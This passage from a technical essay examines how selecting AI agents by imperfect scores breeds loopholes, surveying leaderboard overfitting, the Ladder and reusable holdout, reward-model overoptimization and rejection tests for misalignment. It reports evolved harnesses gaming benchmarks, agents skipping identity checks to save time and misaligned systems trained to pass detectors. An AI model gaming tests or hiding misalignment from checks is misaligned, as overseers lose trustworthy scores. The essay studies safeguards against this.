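Private testing also gives developers more of the voters' questions and choices to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared 29.7 per cent. When they raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. ArenaHard resembles the Arena, so the gain doesn't show how much the model improved at anything else.

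The site also retires models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing without notice to their developers, although the official list of retired models included only 47. Nearly two-thirds of the 205 were open models. Removing so many can distort the ranking of the rest, because the scoring method infers each model's strength from which models it has beaten.

Most of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers about how seldom its model appeared. They disclose this. They submitted private variants of their own to measure the effect. Among other changes, they want the site to publish every score and limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time.

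LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that any developer may submit models for testing, and that it is not unfair to one developer if another submits more. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. Open submission addresses the complaint about favouritism better than the complaint about inflated scores. If every developer tested 27 variants, the competition would be fairer, but all the published scores would be too high.

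### How much of this is selection

All of these cases involve variation and a score that influences what spreads. They differ in how far the score alone decides this and in whether there is heredity, meaning that the next set of candidates is derived from the winner.

| Case | Candidates | What decides | Does the winner become the next starting point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry optimizer | Several edited versions of one agent | Score, then a developer | Yes, if the company repeats the run |
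| AgentCore A/B test | Current version and one rival | Score, then a developer | Yes, if the company repeats the test |
| Power Apps data entry | Current prompt and an evolved rival | Score alone | Yes, automatically |
| GPT-4o update | Old version and one new one | Staff, relying mostly on scores | No, OpenAI withdrew it |
| Chatbot Arena variants | Up to 27 from one developer | The developer, using the score | Not known |

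Only the Power Apps system meets all three of Lewontin's conditions without a person at any stage. It is also the narrowest case, because its agent fills in forms and its users check the results. The Foundry and AgentCore loops meet the conditions when a company keeps using them. The developer's approval then works like a breeder's inspection of each animal, and its value depends on how carefully the developer checks. The GPT-4o and Chatbot Arena cases are closer to one-off choices. In each, a winner was chosen partly for bad reasons because the score was imperfect, but there were no further rounds of selection to build on the result.

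None of these cases shows loopholes accumulating over several generations of deployed agents. The closest examples are the coding agents and graphics-chip programs that researchers evolved in experiments, where a false success in one round could affect the next.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. To document one, a company would need an archive of past configurations and a measure of quality that wasn't used to choose them. It would also have to publish an embarrassing result. Foundry already keeps versions that a company can audit and restore, so some companies may have the archive but not have checked it for this problem.

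The products are also new. In the arithmetic market, accuracy collapsed within 25 rounds. A company that adopted one of the optimizers at the start of June 2026 and promoted a new version every week would not reach its 25th round until late November.

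## Safeguards on what is measured

A company can keep promoting its highest-scoring agents but choose how it scores them. It can test them on tickets that its editors have never seen, account for luck in a winning score, track harm as well as output, and check samples of real work. Most of these safeguards are supported by evidence, mainly from machine-learning competitions and benchmarks, but selection can get around each of them.

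### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test is a test whose results are not used to decide which agents to keep. The customer-service company could set aside 200 old tickets, hide them from the people who edit prompts, and run each month's winners on them. The first result would be a fair estimate of how the winners handle tickets of that kind. If the company then drops a winner for doing badly, it has used the test to select agents, and later results will tend to slightly overstate how well the agents perform.

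This happens because an edit that makes no real difference still changes a few of the 200 results, and about half of such edits raise the total by luck. A company that keeps the edits that raise it and discards the rest gradually builds prompts that suit these particular tickets.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how much luck alone can raise a score. It studied Kaggle, a website where people compete to predict hidden answers and a public leaderboard scores their attempts on part of the hidden data. In the paper's attack, a competitor submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. If the leaderboard uses 4,000 answers, 500 random submissions should produce a combined score of about 58 per cent, but the combined submission does no better than chance on any other data.

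Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, got a similar result from an analysis that looks sound. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, and held out half of the cases. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the first half, confirmed each correlation in the held-out half, and chose 500 of them. A predictor built from these measurements was right more than 63 per cent of the time on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. The held-out half did not reveal the error because the analyst had also used it to choose the measurements.

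### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less about each result. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organiser keeps the held-out answers private and sets a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. When a candidate arrives, the program calculates its score without publishing it.
3. If the score beats the best so far by more than the step, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, as the new best.
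4. Otherwise the program publishes the old best again, and the competitor learns only that the candidate did not improve enough.

If a submission must beat the published best by at least one point to replace it, that best can rise only about 100 times, however many candidates people submit. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n held-out cases, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of (log k ÷ n)^(1/3). The random-answer attack raises an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(k ÷ n), which grows much faster as k increases.

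A second version of the Ladder replaces the fixed step with a requirement that each new best win by at least one standard error, a measure of how much the difference between two candidates varies by chance. This version showed only a small bias under the attack. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings barely changed. That competition had little overfitting (adaptation to the test data that doesn't carry over to new data), so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little to distort a ranking that was already sound.

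A small company would miss more real improvements. Suppose two versions of an agent get different results on 10 per cent of 400 held-out tickets. One standard error is then about 1.6 points, so the Ladder would usually fail to register a real improvement of one point.

Competitors can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the held-out data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company would create the same weakness if each of its teams ran a separate Ladder on the same hidden tickets. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the algorithm, which makes the error shrink somewhat faster as the test grows.

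### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a different program, called Thresholdout, for people who develop candidates on one set of cases and check them on another:

1. The editors study the first set freely, but only the program can use the held-out set.
2. For each candidate, the program compares the average scores on the two sets.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the score on the open set. The editors learn only that the held-out set roughly agrees.
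4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering and the editors need new held-out data.

Only candidates that overfit use up the budget, so the same data can check a very large number of others. When the labels were random, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out half. In another trial, 20 of the 10,000 measurements carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good predictor.

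The formal guarantee needs far more data than most companies have. The paper's formula requires nearly 14 million held-out cases to score 100 candidates to within 10 points with 95 per cent confidence, when fewer than ten of them overfit. The trials used 10,000 cases, with settings that the proof doesn't cover. The customer-service company could still use a budget, for example by replacing its hidden tickets after they have exposed five bad candidates, but it would have no proof that five was the right number.

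### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Ordinary competitors overfit much less than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public leaderboard scores from 120 Kaggle competitions with scores on private data that competitors could not use for feedback. Even for the best submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test cases and one whose 4,000 cases came from seven people. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which covers automated searches over a model's settings, reports no such overfitting in about 60 per cent of runs.

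One explanation is that competitors often keep a change only when it clearly beats their previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that the Ladder enforces roughly this rule. Kaggle competitors also have a reason to distrust small gains on the public leaderboard, because they know the private data will decide the prize, but this incentive is absent when a script promotes agents.

Good strategies may also be simple. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop machine-learning models for eight tasks. The agents did as well or slightly better when they learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, rather than its score. But when the researchers gave agents the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 models scored more than 10 per cent better on that data than on fresh data.

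Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting. They asked a fresh agent to reproduce each model's results from a description of the winning method, at most 128 tokens long, without access to the test data. It failed for all 38 overfitted models and for only 6 of the other 64.

Agent configurations seem to overfit more readily, perhaps because a prompt can contain facts about the test. A configuration consists of a language model and its *harness*, the usual name for the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 automated searches for better harnesses, 21 of which had significantly raised the score. On average, 54 per cent of the gain came from exploiting peculiarities of the test and another 14 per cent from using more computation.

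Gains in selection scores carry over much less to new questions when the AI editor can see the test. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, evolved harnesses for answering questions about videos and varied what the editor could see. When it saw only which answers were right and how the harness had behaved, a harness that scored one point higher in selection was about 0.54 points better on new questions. When it also saw the questions and videos, that fell to 0.30 points. Hiding the questions and videos did not make the best harnesses worse on new questions.

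This is easy to copy, but it conflicts with how editors usually work. Microsoft's optimizer, for example, reads records of failed tasks to find out what went wrong. A company could let the editor read one set of tickets and use another set to choose between the resulting agents. *VERSE* (2026) gives its editor a short summary of the results on the second set each round, and warns that the scores can then overstate performance.

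However, selecting agents on held-out tasks does not reliably produce better ones. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), agents selected on the same tasks that guided their evolution scored 100 per cent on those tasks but 66.7 per cent on a separate test. Selecting on held-out tasks raised the test score only to 67.3 per cent. Ding and colleagues found that held-out selection improved the final result in 10 of 16 settings and worsened it in the other six.

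The held-out questions may also have the same loophole as the visible ones. One of Ding and colleagues' benchmarks is a multiple-choice mathematics test. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option stated that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and that option was always right. All three search systems found the pattern. One evolved harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its held-out score had improved more than its mathematics had. A 128-token description could easily convey this trick, so the check with a fresh agent would probably miss it too.

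### The best of many candidates

Luck also inflates the highest of several scores, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. If 20 identical agents with a true solve rate of 80 per cent each take a 200-ticket test, the highest score will be about 85 per cent on average. With 100 agents, it will be about 87 per cent.

The breeder's equation gives the correction if the company knows how much of the variation is luck. It usually doesn't, so it is simpler to test the winner on 200 new tickets and report only that result. The second test adds little work because only one agent takes it.

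If the winner fails the second test, though, the company must not try the runner-up on the same tickets, then the third-placed agent, and so on until one passes. That would turn the second test into another contest. When each inadequate agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, 14 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one will pass.

An inflated best score can also keep better agents from being promoted. Lin and colleagues estimate that luck raised the current best harness's score by about one point, and every challenger had to beat that inflated score. Of the discarded challengers that the researchers later tested on new questions, 37 per cent were better than the harness they had lost to. A company should therefore retest the current agent alongside its challenger.

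When luck dominates, past tests can be poor predictors of later results, as they are in trading. Wiecki and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared how 888 trading algorithms performed on historical prices and over at least six months afterwards. The Sharpe ratio on historical prices, a standard measure of return relative to risk, explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. The more often a developer had tested an algorithm on past prices, the further its later results fell short of those tests.

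Customer-service scores should be more dependable than trading returns. Six months of returns depend heavily on chance, markets change, and other traders may copy a profitable method. The trading study's warning therefore applies more to noisy scores, such as an agent's monthly complaint count, than to large tests of ordinary tickets.

Fresh data removes luck but leaves any loophole in place.

### Pricing side effects

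Adding measures makes exploiting a loophole less rewarding if at least one of them reflects the damage. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained why relying on a single measure is dangerous. An employee divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a large bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. A fixed wage may then produce better work than the bonus.

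Selection can have the same effect without any agent shifting its effort, as in the arithmetic market that charged for tokens and ignored accuracy.

The most direct solution is to put a price on the neglected task. Xu and colleagues propose paying for independently verified work and fining people for defects, with the fine set to the damage divided by the chance of detection. If a wrongly closed ticket does $50 of damage and auditors check one ticket in ten, the fine should be $500 for each wrongly closed ticket they find. Xu and colleagues prove that people who care only about their average payoff will then take as much care as is best overall.

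This proof doesn't carry over to promotion by rank, because an agent can lose no more than its place. Suppose an agent saves time by wrongly closing nine tickets a month. The auditors have a 39 per cent chance of finding none of them, and in those months the agent ranks near the top and the script copies it. When they do find some, a $4,500 deduction is no worse for the agent's lineage than a smaller one that would also have put it last. Averaging deductions over several months and over all the agents with the same prompt would remove much of this luck.

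The company also has to price damage roughly correctly. If it counts a wrongly closed ticket as a $5 loss when the real loss is $50, selection will favour agents that wrongly close tickets whenever doing so saves more than $5.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard removes the need to decide how many closed tickets make up for a shortfall on another measure, because a candidate that falls below the standard is rejected however many tickets it closes. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a system in which an AI judge, separate from the agent that writes the edits, inspects every proposed edit and rejects those that contain leaked test data or too many added examples.

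It is also useful to require that a new version can still do what the old one did. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that evolved harnesses often succeed at new tasks but fail at some they used to complete, so a higher total score can hide new failures. *DarwinX* (2026) admits only variants that succeed at additional tasks without failing at ones already solved. Its scores rose by an average of about 17 points across four benchmarks, but that gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much this rule contributed.

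Strict standards reject good agents when results vary by chance. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of passing each of 100 tasks has only a 13 per cent chance of passing all of them in a single run. The company could repeat failed tasks to find the failures that were bad luck, but it would have to repeat some of the passed tasks too, or it would miss the passes that were good luck.

Selection also tends to use up any margin above the minimum. If the company requires 90 per cent of customers to be satisfied and politeness takes time, the agents that score best will be those that only just satisfy 90 per cent. The company therefore needs to set the minimum at a level it could accept permanently. The minimum must also apply to behaviour in service, since the Avida organisms met their limit on copying speed only during the test.

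### Later checks by someone else

Some outcomes become clear only after the agent has finished. Thirty days after a ticket closes, the finance department could compare promised refunds with actual payments, and another team could ask a random sample of customers whether the problem had come back. These checks use evidence that the agent did not write. They also take the decision away from the manager whose results improve when tickets close.

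The evidence for this safeguard is mostly indirect. The hidden tests in Xu and colleagues' simulations support independent checking, but the test results were available without delay.

When copying is fast, a harmful lineage can spread while the company waits for outcome data. If the company promotes agents monthly and the data takes two months, a lineage that doubles every month will be four times its original size by the time the first bad result arrives. The company could cap the number of copies until the results are in. Selection would still favour agents whose harm appears after the check or affects customers who don't answer surveys.

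### Objective tests and human judges

Harris recommends basing reproduction on objective tests because human evaluators can be deceived. The GPT-4o update supports this concern, since users' approval had helped to train the model and then counted in favour of releasing it. Flattery can't affect a test that checks a calculation against the right answer.

But objective tests have loopholes too, as the faulty program repairs and graphics-chip programs showed. Ding and colleagues describe a more extreme case from ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and move objects. One search produced a 503-line harness that never used its language model. It looked up likely places for each of 47 objects and followed fixed procedures, such as taking anything that needed cooling to the fridge. It completed every task in the search set, and similar harnesses did almost perfectly on held-out tasks.

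This might be a good result for someone who only needs those household tasks done, because the program is cheap and works, but it would be a poor one for someone who wanted an agent that could cope with an unfamiliar house. The success rate is the same in both cases, so a person has to decide which applies.

Ding and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. An AI agent reads the evolved harness and proposes how to disable any shortcuts it finds, a person reviews the proposal, and the researchers rerun the objective test. The drop in the score is a minimum estimate of how much the shortcuts had raised it, because some may go unnoticed or be too entangled with useful code to remove.

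The customer-service company could divide the work in the same way by ranking agents on verified outcomes and having a person read the winners' prompts and some of their conversations. The reader could reject an agent but not raise its score. Impressing the reader would then help an agent only by preventing rejection, although selection could still favour prompts whose faults are hard to see. Reading one configuration takes perhaps an hour, which is practical for four winners a month but not for hundreds of candidates a night.

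### Tests that resemble normal work

The Avida organisms exploited a test that always used the same numbers. The remedy is to vary whatever the test keeps constant, such as the customer's order history, the age of the account, the wording of the complaint and the time of day.

Superficial changes to a test may leave in place the pattern that gives away the answers. Shuffling the answers in the mathematics test would not have helped, because the harnesses identified the odd option by its wording. The test's designers would have needed to include questions in which that option was wrong. To find such patterns, a company can look for any feature that predicts the right answer more reliably in the test than in real work.

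The language model may also have seen public tests during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Tickets from the previous week are much less likely to have leaked.

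Reviewing random samples of live work is a stronger safeguard. The company chooses closed tickets at random after the agents have finished, so an agent can't tell from a conversation whether anyone will review it. The tickets are also new each month, so this test doesn't become less useful with repeated use, as a fixed test does.

The rarer a fault is, the more tickets reviewers have to check to find it. If an agent wrongly closes 5 per cent of its tickets, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Checking 59 tickets for each of the 20 agents means 1,180 tickets a month, or nearly 100 hours of work at five minutes each. Sampling by lineage instead of by agent would reduce this work considerably once a few lineages dominate.

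Reviewers can still miss a fault that does not show in the conversation. A message promising a refund looks the same whether or not the agent issued the refund. Reviewers have to check the payment as well, or selection will favour agents that make convincing promises.

### Rare, severe faults

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss the rare failures that Müller and colleagues warned about. If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of completing 1,000 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the company can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

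Testing many candidates weakens this assurance. If 20 agents each have a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes without a failure. To keep the same confidence across all 20, the company would have to double the limit to 0.6 per cent.

A fault is more dangerous when it saves time, because selection favours it. Suppose one configuration skips the identity check before changing a customer's bank details. This saves a minute on every such ticket, but once in 2,000 tickets it lets a thief take over an account. The configuration has a 61 per cent chance of passing a 1,000-ticket test and a 64 per cent chance of getting through a 900-ticket month without an incident, so in most months its score reflects the time saved but not the risk. Once it has spread to all 20 agents, the company will lose about nine accounts a month.

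Harris concludes on theoretical grounds that if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for people, the results can be catastrophic even when evolution has maximized the agents' fitness. Average performance is a poor guide in such cases because one failure can outweigh thousands of successes.

It helps to measure the unsafe step instead of the harm it can cause. If the system records every identity check, a sample of 29 relevant tickets has a 95 per cent chance of exposing an agent that skips the check on even a tenth of them. The software that holds the bank details should keep this record, since an agent could write a false one. Better still, that software could refuse any change to the details until the check is complete, so that no configuration could gain by skipping it.

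## Safeguards on the strength and scope of selection

Any score will have some loopholes, however carefully a company designs it. The company can also limit how strongly it selects on that score and how widely it deploys each round's winners. Both kinds of limit mean somewhat less improvement, and few researchers have tested them on agents.

### Counting selection in bits

Keeping half of the candidates applies one bit of selection. Keeping a proportion p applies log₂(1/p) bits, so keeping the top 20 per cent applies 2.3 bits and keeping the top 1 per cent applies 6.6. Bits add up across rounds, so twelve monthly rounds that each keep the top 20 per cent apply at most 28 bits, as much as picking the top one in 244 million candidates at once. The real effect is smaller because part of each round's selection is based on luck and later candidates are often near-copies of one another.

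The customer-service company selects much less strongly than this, because 12 of its 20 agents are neither promoted nor retired in each round. When agents leave different numbers of descendants, the number of bits is the average of w log₂ w, where w is an agent's number of descendants divided by the average. The four promoted agents each have a w of 2 and contribute 2, while the others contribute nothing. The average over all 20 agents is 0.4 bits a round, or 4.8 bits a year, which is like picking the top one in 28.

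AI researchers more often study best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. They measure how far this shifts the model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

in units called nats, each worth 1.44 bits. The best of five comes to 0.81 nats, or 1.2 bits. That is only half as much as keeping the top 20 per cent, although both keep one candidate in five. A fixed cutoff excludes every candidate below it, whereas the best of five may be mediocre if all five are poor. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound. A model that always writes the same answer, for example, gives the program nothing to choose between.

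### How much selection a score can support

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to systematically measure how true quality changes as selection on an imperfect score increases. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a large model's ratings as the true quality. They trained smaller models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model and used the smaller models' ratings as the score. As selection increased, true quality rose at first, then fell while the score kept rising.

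For best-of-n, they found that the gain in true quality follows

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how fast the score's errors catch up. The gain peaks when d is α/2β and disappears when d is α/β. Since divergence is d squared, four times as much selection as gives the best result gives no gain at all. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, or about 14 bits. Larger scoring models had a smaller β, so they could support more selection.

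The customer-service company can't work out from these figures how many bits are safe. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on the score instead of picking its best answers, the divergence was much larger for a similar change in quality. They therefore advise against using divergence to compare different methods. Their experiment also has no copying or inheritance, and its "true quality" is a score from another model.

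Later work has repeated the basic result and shown that quality does not always rise before it falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used different models, with 12,600 answers to each question. In some runs, quality rose and then fell. In others, selecting by score lowered quality from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. Their theory also allows quality to rise throughout, or to fall first and then rise.

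Khalaf and colleagues state that as selection gets stronger, quality changes direction at most once. This is true if quality also changes direction at most once between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring candidates, but not in general. Suppose that, ranked from lowest score to highest, the first 50 per cent of candidates are bad, the next 40 per cent are good, the next 9.9 per cent are bad but exploit a loophole in the scoring, and the top 0.1 per cent are good. The highest scorer is then good 61 per cent of the time among three randomly chosen candidates, 5 per cent among 50, and about 99 per cent among 5,000. A company that tested only a few strengths of selection could therefore misjudge the effects of others.

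*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the safe amount of selection depends on the data behind the score. In its mathematical model, K nats of selection can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, so doubling a gain that was at this limit takes at least four times as much selection. If the score was learned from M comparisons, the gain also can't exceed √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations. With 600 comparisons, the maximum gain therefore stops rising at about 7 nats of selection. With 300,000, it stops rising at about 13 nats, so 500 times as much data supports less than twice as much selection.

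Tests of the prediction used scoring models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest quality reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted, although the logarithm alone fitted almost equally well for the smallest scoring model. For a company that uses a language model as a judge, this suggests that a few hundred human ratings won't support years of strong selection. The exact limits depend on assumptions that agents may not meet, such as independent, normally distributed quality and no new variants.

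### Rare but very large errors

The worked example with V and L assumed normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the result can be quite different if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. They model the score as true quality plus an independent error and keep only candidates above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, raising the threshold far enough brings average quality back to its level before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality can rise indefinitely.

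Stricter selection can produce a smaller improvement when some scores are wrong. Suppose a score measures quality perfectly, except that a logging fault gives one agent in 1,000 an enormous score regardless of its quality. If a company with a very large fleet keeps the top 20 per cent, average quality rises by 1.4 standard deviations, since only one in 200 of the agents kept has a faulty score. If it keeps the top 1 per cent, average quality rises by 2.4 standard deviations. If it keeps the top 0.1 per cent, all the agents kept have faulty scores and average quality doesn't rise.

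Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available models that score answers, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They warn that future scores may differ, and that errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the error determines whether excessive selection is merely useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives an example in which the largest errors occur where quality is lowest, so selecting on the score drives quality towards its minimum.

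The customer-service company could cap how much any one result counts. For example, it could ignore tickets an agent closes beyond twice the department's average. A logging fault could still get an agent promoted, but it couldn't dominate averages taken over several months or a whole lineage. The company should also inspect any agent with an exceptional score before copying it.

### Keeping more candidates and testing them for longer

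Intense selection also limits long-run improvement, a problem animal breeders have studied for decades. In *A Theory of Limits in Artificial Selection* (1960), the geneticist Alan Robertson pointed out that a small group of parents loses useful genes by chance, and later selection can't bring them back. If many genes each add a small amount to a trait, the total response is at most about 2N times the response in the first generation, where N is the effective number of parents.

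With a fixed number of candidates, N is proportional to the share kept, p, and the first response is proportional to the selection intensity, i. The limit is therefore proportional to p × i.

| Share kept | Selection intensity, i | p × i |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.027 |

Keeping the top 20 per cent instead of the top half makes the first round's gain 75 per cent larger but lowers the eventual limit by 30 per cent.

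This theory applies only loosely to agents. Retiring a configuration removes all its useful features, because agents don't mix features the way animals mix genes. But a company can store retired configurations, and its editors keep adding new variation, which Robertson's calculation leaves out. The theory also concerns the selected trait, which here is the score. If the score has a harmful loophole, a higher limit means agents can eventually exploit it more, although they get there more slowly.

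The main drawback of weaker selection is slower improvement. A company that keeps the top half of its agents needs 1.75 rounds to improve as much as it would in one round by keeping the top 20 per cent. It also keeps bad agents longer. If an agent wrongly closes 50 tickets a month, each extra month before its retirement leaves another 50 problems unsolved. A company can avoid much of this drawback by immediately withdrawing any agent that causes serious harm and being patient only about differences in score.

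Longer trials reduce the influence of luck. In the independent case of the worked example, a four-month trial would halve the standard deviation of the noise and raise the gain in V from 0.93 to 1.14 per round. But each round would take four times as long, so the gain per month would fall by about 70 per cent. In the trade-off case, V falls each round, and reducing the noise makes that fall slightly larger.

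### Deciding when to stop

Gao and colleagues also tried penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour as it trained on the score. The penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. It prevented the later decline but did not improve quality at a given distance from the original behaviour. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

To stop at the right time, a company needs some measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure that calculates the best strength of selection from a sample of answers with both scores and true ratings. They also use a softer form of best-of-n, in which higher-scoring answers are more likely to be chosen but the top one isn't always chosen. In one simulation, where the score was wrong only for the top 5 per cent of answers, well-tuned soft selection from about 50 or more candidates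 gave about 10 per cent better quality than always taking the top-scoring answer.

For soft selection, the best strength is where the covariance between quality and score, weighted by each answer's chance of winning, falls to zero. The Price equation gives the same condition for agents, so a company could audit its agents every few months and pause promotions when high scorers no longer do the job better than low scorers.

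A small department can detect only strong relationships this way. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 audited agents, and detecting the correlation of −0.11 in the trade-off case requires about 650. The company could pool several months of audits or compare a few lineages closely instead of many individuals.

Waiting for the score to level off is a poor safeguard because quality may start to fall while the score is still rising, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Wahi describes a production system in which one language model judged another's explanations of defects. Changing the prompt to use the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

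Wahi also discusses limits on how much of a prompt an editor may change in each round. These limits make changes easier to review, but they don't restrict how much the agent's behaviour changes. A single edit can replace a large block, many small edits can add up, and one added line can change how an agent handles every customer.

A modest limit on selection doesn't help much if the loophole is already common. In one of Wahi's numerical examples, half of all outputs are worthless but get a high score. Even a deliberately restricted search then lowers average quality from 0.31 to 0.04 on a scale from zero to one. The example is a calculation that doesn't involve a language model, but it applies to any fleet in which half the agents already exploit a loophole.

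### Using a test only to reject agents

A company might have a test for misalignment, which is when an agent's aims differ from those its developers intended. It could use the test to optimise its agents, for example by adding the test result to their score, or only to reject agents that fail. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), an Alignment Forum post, Matt MacDermott argues that these uses have very different effects.

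MacDermott supposes that 10 per cent of AI systems turn out aligned, and that a test passes 90 per cent of aligned systems and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Of 100 systems, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would then pass. If the developers discard every failure and start again from scratch, the first system to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. But if they train a system to pass, and small changes are enough to hide misalignment, the chance probably stays near 10 per cent, because training would mostly make detectable misalignment undetectable.

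The benefit depends on starting from scratch. A company that edits a rejected agent and resubmits it is also optimising against the test, but more slowly. Suppose each edit has a one-in-ten chance of making a rejected agent pass and never changes whether the agent is aligned.

| Edits allowed after the first test | Aligned share of agents that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 20 | 11% |

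With unlimited edits, every agent eventually passes and the aligned share returns to 10 per cent. This would happen faster if editors learned why agents failed.

Even repeated fresh attempts may be less reassuring than they seem. A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that the attempts usually come from the same people and methods, so each failure is evidence that the method is poor. Suppose a company's method produces aligned agents either 19 per cent or 1 per cent of the time, and both rates are equally likely. An agent that passes on the first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the company rejects ten agents before one passes, the agent that passes has only a 25 per cent chance. The number of rejections is therefore worth recording along with the pass.

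MacDermott accepts that developers normally use earlier results to decide what to try next, which pure rejection doesn't allow, but notes that this causes much less overfitting than training directly on the test. The reply adds that training on a test can be better if it makes enough systems aligned in the first place. In MacDermott's example, training that raised the aligned share above 50 per cent would do better than rejection, even if the test then became useless. Both posts are arguments with no experiments behind them.

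Promotion can also undo the benefit of a rejection test. Suppose half of the agents that pass are misaligned, and these leave 20 per cent more copies than the others in each monthly round because they exploit a loophole. After a year, 90 per cent of the agents will be misaligned. Retesting won't stop this, because the misaligned agents all inherited the ability to pass.

### Going back to an earlier version

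*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on reversing changes to an agent. A program called Pythia wrote prompts for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. In each of seven rounds, a language model examined the current prompt's mistakes and rewrote the prompt. One set of 200 notes guided the rewriting, and another 200 tested the results.

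Rewriting made the prompts worse overall, so the researchers tried two remedies. A "guiding agent" watched the process and ordered a change of direction whenever results stopped improving. A "selector agent" let all seven rounds finish and then restored the version that had done best on the first set of notes. The table gives each prompt's F1 score on the second set. F1 combines the share of real cases that a prompt finds with the share of its reported cases that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

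| Symptom (share of notes) | Round 1 | Round 7 | Guiding agent | Best earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog (3%) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

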